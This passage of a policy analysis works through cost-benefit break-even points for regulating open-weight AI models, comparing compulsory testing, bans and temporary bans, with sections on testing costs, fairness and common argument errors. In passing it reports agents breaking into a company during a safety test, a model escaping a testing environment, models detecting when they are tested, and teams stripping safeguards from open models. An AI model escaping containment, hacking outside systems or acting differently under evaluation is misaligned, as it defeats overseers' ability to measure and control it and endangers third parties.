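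The same formula gives 1 in 400 for the ban, but that compares the ban with doing nothing. To beat testing, the ban's extra benefit has to exceed its extra cost, which happens above

($1 billion − $20 million) ÷ ($1 trillion × (0.4 − 0.2)) = 0.0049, or about 1 in 200.

Between 1 in 400 and 1 in 200, the ban is worth its cost but testing is worth more.

Testing is the better choice from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 200, a fiftyfold range, so the regulator can choose it without knowing the probability precisely. She has much less reason for confidence near 1 in 200, because no existing evidence could distinguish 1 in 190 from 1 in 210. The laboratory trial suggested roughly 400 added deaths a year, equivalent to a probability of 1 in 250, but its range runs from fewer deaths than before to the equivalent of 1 in 59. Schuett and colleagues recommend that developers validate their risk estimates and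 report how close a model is to a threshold, which matters most when the estimate is uncertain and near the threshold, as it is here.

The regulator could also choose an option between the two measures. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that depend on how safe a model has proved to be, so that only the riskier models face restrictions. Suppose the regulator tests every model and blocks only those that fail. If this removed 30 per cent of the added risk and cost honest users $100 million a year on top of the cost of testing, it would be better than testing alone if the risk were above 1 in 1,000. A full ban would be better than this option only if the risk were above about 1 in 110.

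### What testing costs

Published figures suggest that $20 million a year would pay for a lot of testing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine sets of tasks covering ordinary skills such as coding and customer service. Eight repeats for reliability would raise this to about $320,000. In its own tests, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60, though a reliable result takes many tasks and repeats.

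Independent experts cost more than computing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) loosely estimate that a basic outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. Continuous auditing, which is not yet practical, might cost several million dollars a year. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on testing new capabilities, suggests that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions a year. At these prices, $20 million would buy up to 20 of the deeper audits.

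It could still be too little for some purposes. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a harder hacking test might need unpublished security flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A hundred of them would cost $5 million to $10 million. Casper and colleagues point out that there are thousands of open models, and that it is expensive to retrain each one the way an attacker might. Even at Hugging Face's price of about $36,000 a model, including repeats, testing a thousand altered versions would cost $36 million.

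The largest cost of testing may be the delay. If honest users would lose $1 billion from a year without these models, they would lose about $58 million from a three-week wait. Adding this to the $20 million raises the break-even point for testing from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,600. Testing is still worth its cost at 1 in 1,000, but a regulator who counts only the testers' bills will greatly underestimate that cost.

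Tests can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of an AISI testing environment, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites. The budget therefore has to cover secure facilities as well as testers.

### How much risk testing removes

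Nobody has measured the share of risk that testing removes, so the assumed 20 per cent is much less certain than the cost. AISI has found that tests with a fixed computing budget can underestimate what newer models can do. Axios reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Testers also rely on companies to give them access voluntarily.

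A legal duty could fix some of these problems. It could guarantee testers enough time and require the developer to give them the weights, which it is about to publish anyway. It wouldn't stop models from behaving differently under test.

If testing removed only 5 per cent of the added risk, it would be worth requiring when that risk was above 1 in 2,500. Testing this weak would also strengthen the case for a ban, which would be the better choice when the added risk was above about 1 in 360.

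*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that researchers record the effectiveness and burden of each evaluation, so that a regulator can choose the least burdensome among equally effective ones. Price is a poor guide to effectiveness. Hugging Face reports a comparison in which one system completed 40 per cent of a set of web tasks and cost $1,577 to test, while another completed 42 per cent and cost $171.

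### How the break-even points move

The official American value of a life is higher than the assumed $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. A "statistical life" means one death prevented among many people, when nobody knows who would have died.

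| Change to one assumption | Testing pays above | Ban beats testing above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Each death counts as $14.2 million | 1 in 14,200 | 1 in 290 |
| Each death counts as $5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 |
| The catastrophe kills 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 90 per cent of misusers switch models | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 50 |
| The ban costs $5 billion a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40 |

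The official value makes both measures look better but does not change which is best at any of the three probabilities. The size of the catastrophe matters much more. If each one killed only 50 people, roughly the level at which California's law begins to apply, testing would be worth its cost only if there were more than one added catastrophe every five years. The ban would be better than testing only if there were nearly ten a year.

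If more misusers switch to other models, a ban is likely to sacrifice fewer benefits, because honest users can switch too. When the share of misusers who switch rises from 60 to 90 per cent, the share who don't falls to a quarter of what it was. If honest users' losses also fell to a quarter, the ban would cost $250 million a year and would be better than testing at probabilities above about 1 in 220, almost the same threshold as before. A critic who says that everyone will switch to a foreign model therefore cannot also count the whole $1 billion as a loss.

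### Waiting when nobody can undo a release

The example so far assumes that the regulator must choose once and for all. If she can revisit the decision, she may do better to ban release for now, because she can lift a ban later but cannot recall published weights.

Suppose her estimate of 1 in 1,000 is an average of two possibilities. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the models are dangerous, with a yearly probability of catastrophe of 1 in 100, and a 9 in 10 chance that they add no risk. Suppose also that a year of research would show which is true. Ignoring interest, her options over ten years are:

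| Policy | Expected net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | −$6 billion |
| Compulsory testing | $1.8 billion |
| Ban for one year, then keep it only if the models are dangerous | $2.1 billion |

The one-year ban loses $600 million. It then has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to nine more years of a ban worth $3 billion a year, which adds an expected $2.7 billion. A ban can therefore be worthwhile for a year even if it would be a bad permanent policy.

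Developers can monitor and withdraw closed models. Releasing those models at once would therefore avoid the first year's loss and still secure the later $2.7 billion, so waiting would be a mistake.

The advantage of waiting depends on how long the research takes. If it took two years, the temporary ban's net benefit would fall to $1.2 billion, less than that of testing. If a foreign developer published an equally capable model during the first year, the later benefit could disappear. AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months makes this a serious possibility. A legislature that wants time for research should therefore set a deadline and say what it needs to find out.

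Waiting is also cheaper if people can use the model in the meantime. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered wider access through a service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Suppose such a service gave honest users three quarters of the benefit of open weights and gave attackers no help. The first year of waiting would cost $250 million and prevent $400 million in expected losses, so it would be worthwhile even before the research produced an answer.

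### Fairness and abuse of power

Fair imputation depends on whether a developer trained a model to plan poisonings or published a general-purpose one that a stranger misused, but net benefit is the same in both cases. At a probability of 1 in 100, a ban would prevent an expected 200 more deaths a year than testing. That may be a good reason to stop a release, but it doesn't make the developer an accomplice to an attack, so any penalty should be only for breaking the rule.

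A total also doesn't show how the cost is distributed. A loss of $1 billion is $100 each if it falls evenly on ten million users. If half of it fell evenly on 500 small companies that had built products on these models, each would lose $1 million and many might close. The $20 million cost of testing is easier to spread. If 300 million residents shared it, each would pay about 7 cents.

Another approach is to exempt small developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has given to members of Congress. Under the framework behind it, the rules would bind a developer only if its models are very large and it also meets one of two financial tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. This would exempt universities, but also a small company with a dangerous model.

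The draft has stronger protections against abuse of power. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. These limits make it harder for an official to use the power against a political opponent. But "near-term" suits closed models better than open ones, because an attacker may first misuse an open model years after its release, when a court order can no longer stop him.

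Requiring a judge's approval would also provide some of the free-speech protections that Vagle wants, whether or not weights count as speech. In American law, such protections usually include clear standards, a prompt decision and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They have little downside when a model is harmless, and a regulator with good evidence should be able to satisfy them.

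### Common mistakes

Several mistakes recur in arguments about open weights, on both sides:

- Counting total risk instead of added risk. Someone who blamed DeepSeek's model for all the damage in the attacks that CrowdStrike reported would be making this mistake. Similarly, the experts' forecast that AI could raise the yearly chance of a deliberate or accidental epidemic by 1.2 percentage points covers closed models too. A regulator who used it as the added risk from open weights would choose the ban at once.
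- Treating no incidents as no risk. Baker Botts note that, judging by the leading laboratories' recent incident reports, AI has not yet caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. They don't conclude that the risk is low, and a critic who did would be wrong. Even at a yearly probability of 1 in 100, where the ban is the better choice, there is a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe.
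- Assuming that everyone will comply, or that nobody will. If a ban removed all the added risk, it would exactly break even at 1 in 1,000, where it actually loses $600 million. An American ban on publishing weights would not stop anyone from using the Chinese models that the Manhattan Institute calls the global default. Reuters reports that Airbnb already uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service. But a ban can still stop some people, and Khawam argues that export controls can work at the right chokepoints.
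- Counting only one side's losses. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is to innovation and liberty, from government restrictions, and not to security. This may be true of a ban, but nobody can tell which risk is greater without estimating both. Nor does an argument against favouring closed models count against a test that applies to open and closed models alike. Supporters of a ban make the opposite mistake when they count the deaths it would prevent and leave out what honest users would lose.
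- Relying on an old judgement. *The open weight paradox* quotes the US Commerce Department's view that the benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The department wrote this in a rule that it moved to withdraw in May 2025. It was careful to write "currently", and anyone who cites the judgement now has to show that it is still true of much more capable models.
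- Assuming that each attacker must do all the work himself. Retraining the largest open models is difficult, but Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. After that, an amateur needs only enough computing power to run it, which he may be able to rent.
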